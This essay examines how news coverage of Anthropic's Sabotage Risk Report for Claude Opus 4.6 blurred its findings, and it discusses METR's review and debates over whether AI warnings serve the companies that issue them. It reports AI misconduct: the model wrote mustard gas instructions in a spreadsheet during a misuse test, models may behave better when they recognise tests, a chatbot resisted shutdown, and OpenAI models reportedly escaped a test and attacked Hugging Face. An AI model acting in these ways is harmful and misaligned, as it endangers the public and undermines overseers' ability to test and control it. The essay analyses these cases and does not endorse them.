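An accurate warning can still mislead people about how worried to be. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published on 10 February 2026, rated one risk from the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model as "very low but not negligible". Within a day, news sites reported that the model had assisted in developing chemical weapons. Both statements came from the report, but they concern different dangers.

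### What Anthropic tested

The chemical weapons sentence was one of 16 findings that Anthropic copied into the report from the model's system card. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had shown "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" when operating a computer, and that in some instances they had knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts towards chemical weapons and "other heinous crimes".

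The system card describes the experiment behind this sentence. In a small pilot, Anthropic had another AI model play the user. That model could set up a simulated computer with a word processor and a spreadsheet program, where it tried to get Claude to do something harmful. In one of the two cases Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4.6 used a spreadsheet to write detailed instructions for making mustard gas, though nobody made a weapon. In the other, it worked on the accounts of a fictional group that the test strongly implied was a criminal gang.

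Anthropic meant "elevated" in comparison with text conversations, where it saw such behaviour much less often or not at all. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as badly in the pilot, so the weakness was not new. Anthropic concluded that its usual training was probably less effective when the model operated a computer.

Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts, so the failure rate is unknown. Two failures would be a rate of 10 per cent in 20 attempts, but only 0.4 per cent in 500. The true rate could also be higher than the pilot suggested, because Anthropic found that the model often recognised tests and that this probably made it somewhat less willing to cooperate with misuse in them.

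The phrase "in small ways" is also debatable. Giving detailed instructions for a chemical weapon is a serious failure to refuse, even if they add little to what a determined person could find elsewhere. Anthropic did not compare the instructions with other sources, so the finding shows that the model would provide them but not how much extra help they gave.

In a finding that sounds worse, the same system card says reviewers saw rare transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave "significant uplift" on making explosives or illegal drugs. Anthropic did not include this finding in the list it copied into the risk report, and neither Axios nor NDTV mentioned it in their stories about the report.

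### From the report to the headlines

Anthropic's "very low" rating covers sabotage. The company defines this as a model using its access to an organisation's systems, on its own initiative, to tamper with those systems or the organisation's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It expressly excluded threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role, so the rating does not cover misuse. A reader who took "very low" as reassurance about chemical weapons would be mistaken, as would one who thought Claude had helped a real weapons programme.

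The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* drew on the system card. Other outlets worked from the risk report, and their headlines were less specific:

- Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*
- NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*
- SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*
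- Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage* (2026), whose full headline adds that the model "aided chemical weapons research in tests"

| Outlet | What it kept | What it lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Both cases, the test setting, and the similar result for Claude Opus 4.5 | Very little |
| Axios | "In small ways", the computer setting, and the fact that the rating concerned models acting largely on their own | "Very low" became "low", and the headline does not mention tests |
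| SOFX | The test setting | "In small ways" appears in the article but not in the headline |
| Upstox | The test setting, and "limited assistance" in the summary | "Covert sabotage" leaves out that testers had told the model to complete a hidden task |
| NDTV | Anthropic's full sentence, and the correct rating much further down | The opening runs separate tests together |

NDTV said the chemical weapons finding came when Anthropic pushed the model to optimise its goals. Anthropic had given that kind of instruction in a different test, about manipulating other participants. One line of an AI-written summary above the article reads "The AI assisted in chemical weapon development" without mentioning a test, which suggests that somebody was developing a weapon and Claude helped.

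Even an expert can leave out details of a test when retelling it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines how Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described an experiment in which a chatbot faced being shut down. Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." The researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and given it an email explaining how it might copy itself to another server.

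### What METR's review supports

METR examined an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It rated 15 of Anthropic's claims in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four, and was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests.

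METR judged that Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, but found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven of the 15 claims. The company had relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without studying closely how the model behaved when it recognised them as tests. It had also offered little evidence of what the model could not do, mainly a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace a junior researcher. Five first answered that this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

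METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody reading the report on the day Anthropic published it had that evidence.

These ratings apply to a version that Anthropic revised in March after hearing METR's criticisms. METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the original February version, which raised two more significant problems and six more minor ones but reached the same overall conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, a power that METR hopes to remove from future agreements.

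METR did not assess the chemical weapons finding that made the headlines, because misuse was outside the report's scope. The public therefore cannot use METR's review to judge that finding. METR's concern about artificial scenarios still applies to it, because a model that recognises a misuse test may behave better than it would with a real criminal.

### The charge that warnings serve the companies

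Some critics regard such warnings as advertising, because calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic, his main competitor, of "fear-based marketing" after Anthropic's Dario Amodei unveiled a restricted model and, just afterwards, repeated a warning about jobs, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

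The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings with "fear, uncertainty, and doubt", a phrase that the former IBM engineer Gene Amdahl used in the 1970s to criticise salespeople who frightened customers away from a competitor's product. The comparison is inexact, because the two companies are warning about their own products.

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

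A month later Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, responded to Anthropic's disputed report on the GTG-1002 espionage group by accusing the company of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence", The Stack reported. US senator Chris Murphy had called for tougher regulation in response to the same report (The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). In 2023 LeCun had accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture, according to Futurism.

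Regulation can favour large companies even when it applies equally to everyone. A licence that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but all the revenue of a startup earning $10 million. *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, in The Conversation, quotes Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, calling licences "a kinda moat".

The critics also have commercial interests. Meta and Stability AI released open models that strict licensing could have restricted, Altman competes with Anthropic for customers, and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

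Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Albergotti (2025) called the accusation "a convenient line" for people who want AI development to go faster.

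### Testing the charge

The Opus 4.6 finding was poor advertising because Anthropic was admitting that its safety training worked less well in ordinary office software, which is an embarrassing fault and doesn't suggest unusual power. The charge of advertising fits Claude Mythos Preview much better, because a model too good at hacking for general release sounds impressive, though British government testers then confirmed that Mythos was unusually capable. A warning can be both good advertising and true, so a company's motive justifies checking the warning but not rejecting it.

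If companies issue warnings only for profit, they would be expected to avoid warnings that lose them more than they gain. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, although it gained influence and powerful partners in return. If it hoped regulation would burden its rivals, the opposite happened in June, when the government's export controls forced only Anthropic to withdraw models.

LeCun also opposed that restriction. At a trade fair in Paris, he compared it to banning the printing press and pointed out that many new Chinese models were open, according to TechCentral.ie. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because the US government had made American companies limit their models' cyber capabilities (Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*). The restrictions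 therefore led Hugging Face to use open models, the kind LeCun feared regulation would eliminate.

Some people called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt. Platformer's author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for days and that law enforcement had become involved. He accepted that OpenAI might gain something by presenting the failure as proof of its models' ability, but doubted that this would outweigh the damage.

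A warning that harms the company is evidence of sincerity only if the company expected the harm. Anthropic could hardly have predicted the June controls when it issued the Mythos warning in April, so they are weak evidence of its motives. Later warnings are better evidence. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials saw AI leaders as a growing political liability in October. Yet VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day in early December. Sacks called Amodei's proposal regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). He could still be right, since a large company might accept limits that hurt it if they would hurt smaller rivals more.

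There is little evidence that fear sells AI products. Fortune (2024) reported an experiment in which about 200 people saw products labelled either "AI-powered" or "high tech". The AI label made them less willing to buy in every case. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) found in an experiment with 401 participants that companies gained nothing by falsely claiming to use AI. Neither experiment tested a warning, and a bank choosing a security tool may react very differently from someone buying a television.

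Self-interest can also make a company say too little. According to Axios, Amodei himself has said that AI companies lack incentives to be honest about risk, given the money and power at stake. Readers therefore have the most reason to suspect exaggeration when a company describes how powerful its model is. When a company admits that a safeguard failed, it is more likely to have understated the problem than exaggerated it.

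### How people react to warnings

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans and some Britons. The experiments tested whether frightening headlines about AI made people less concerned about its present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

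This table shows how people who read about catastrophe differed from the control group. The adjusted P value estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, after allowing for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
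| The same | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How serious present harms would be | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 per cent of its range. One result fits the idea that fear distracts people from present harms. Participants in the second experiment rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower, but this narrowly missed the usual standard of evidence, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people remained more worried about AI's present harms than about catastrophe.

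An experiment on individuals cannot show what happens in a parliament or a newsroom, where time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes this point about regulators and funders. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found little support for the argument that discussing existential risk distracts from immediate concerns, partly because attention to those concerns had held steady or grown as discussion of existential risk increased. But both could have grown because AI itself became more important, so discussion of existential risk could still have drawn some attention away from immediate concerns.

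Other researchers have studied longer arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk before and after the event to see how their estimates of the risk changed. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, so their reactions are a poor guide to the wider public's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts articles on AI safety and found a slight rise in concern that could have been due to chance.

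People who fear AI also tend to want more regulation, but surveys cannot show that warnings cause this. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) linked fear of uncontrollable AI with greater concern about misinformation and weak regulation. Support for new legal requirements depended heavily on whether people thought existing policy went far enough. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with 14,239 observations, also found a strong relationship between perceived risk and people's preferences.

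None of this research tested a company's warning that criminals could misuse its model. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so participants were not judging a company that sold the product. The closest experiment, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), studies the short disclaimers that chatbots display, but it concerns health advice. It measures both people's trust in a chatbot and their confidence in deciding when to rely on it. Studies of misuse warnings should also measure both, because a good warning may improve people's decisions without making them more afraid.

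A better experiment would randomly assign people to read one of three versions of the same finding about Claude: NDTV's opening, Anthropic's original sentence, or a version with the missing context. It could also vary whether the finding was said to come from Anthropic or a government tester. Researchers could measure how likely people thought an attack was, whether they trusted the source and what they planned to do. To detect a difference as small as 7 per cent of the scale, they would need several hundred people in each group.

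### Repetition and imitation

Frequent warnings might make people stop listening, but no study of AI warnings has established this. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read headlines on a single occasion, so the experiments could not measure a gradual loss of attention. The impatience in Washington and the dismissive replies that Platformer received are consistent with fatigue, but they could also come from distrust of the companies or disagreement with them.

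Companies could make their warnings easier to tell apart. If a company uses equally grave language for a spreadsheet pilot and for a model that can break into well-defended systems, readers cannot tell which one deserves their attention. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes how, when a company warns of catastrophe while spending heavily to speed up development, critics see the warning as hypocrisy or marketing. A company can avoid some of this criticism by saying what it changed because of the danger it describes.

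Publicity could also give criminals ideas. The method described in Anthropic's GTG-1002 report spread to other attackers within a year, and some of them may have read about it. But researchers had built a similar system before the report appeared, so the timing alone does not show that publicity caused the spread.

AI companies have the records to investigate whether warnings lead to more requests about the crimes they describe. After a widely covered warning, a company could count requests about the publicised crime and compare them with requests about similar crimes that received no coverage. If both rose equally, general growth in use would be a likelier explanation than the warning. The company would also have to exclude journalists and curious users trying to reproduce the story, which could be difficult because their requests might look the same as those from people planning a crime.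 No company appears to have published such a comparison.

### What makes a warning proportionate

A reader needs to know both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *Big bang, low bar* argues against dismissing extreme risks from AI just because they are uncertain, since the worse an outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to mention a chemical weapons finding from a small pilot, but it does not justify writing as though an attack were likely.

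The reader also needs to know what the model adds to existing tools, which safeguards would hinder misuse, how uncertain the evidence is, and what to do. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), merely stating that a risk exists is not effective communication, because it ignores how people will understand the message and whether they will act on it. "The model refuses 90 per cent of the time" sounds safer than "the model helps one time in ten", and the paper recommends the less comforting form. Giving both would make it harder for a company to reassure people, or for a headline writer to frighten them, through wording alone.

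Anthropic's two documents answer only some of these questions about the chemical weapons finding:

| Question | What Anthropic disclosed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it? | More common when operating a computer than in text conversations | The number of attempts and failures |
| How severe could it be? | One case involved instructions for a chemical weapon | Whether the instructions would work |
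| What does the model add? | Nothing | A comparison with a search engine or a textbook |
| What safeguards exist? | Anthropic released the model with extra protections against weapons misuse, but left external safeguards out of this assessment | Whether they would have blocked the answer |
| How uncertain is it? | It was a small pilot, and the model may behave better in tests | An error margin |
| What should the reader do? | Nothing specific to this finding | Advice for businesses that let Claude operate a computer |

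NDTV's summary line, "The AI assisted in chemical weapon development", could become:

> In a small test on a simulated computer, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote instructions for making a chemical weapon, a kind of help it gave rarely or never in text conversations. Anthropic has not said how often this happened, whether the instructions would help someone with a search engine, or whether its other safeguards would have blocked them. Ordinary users don't need to do anything, but businesses that let Claude operate a computer should not rely on its refusals alone.

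This is too long for a headline, but "Claude refuses fewer harmful requests when using a computer, Anthropic finds" would fit. Anthropic could also have made accurate coverage easier by including the number of attempts in its original sentence.
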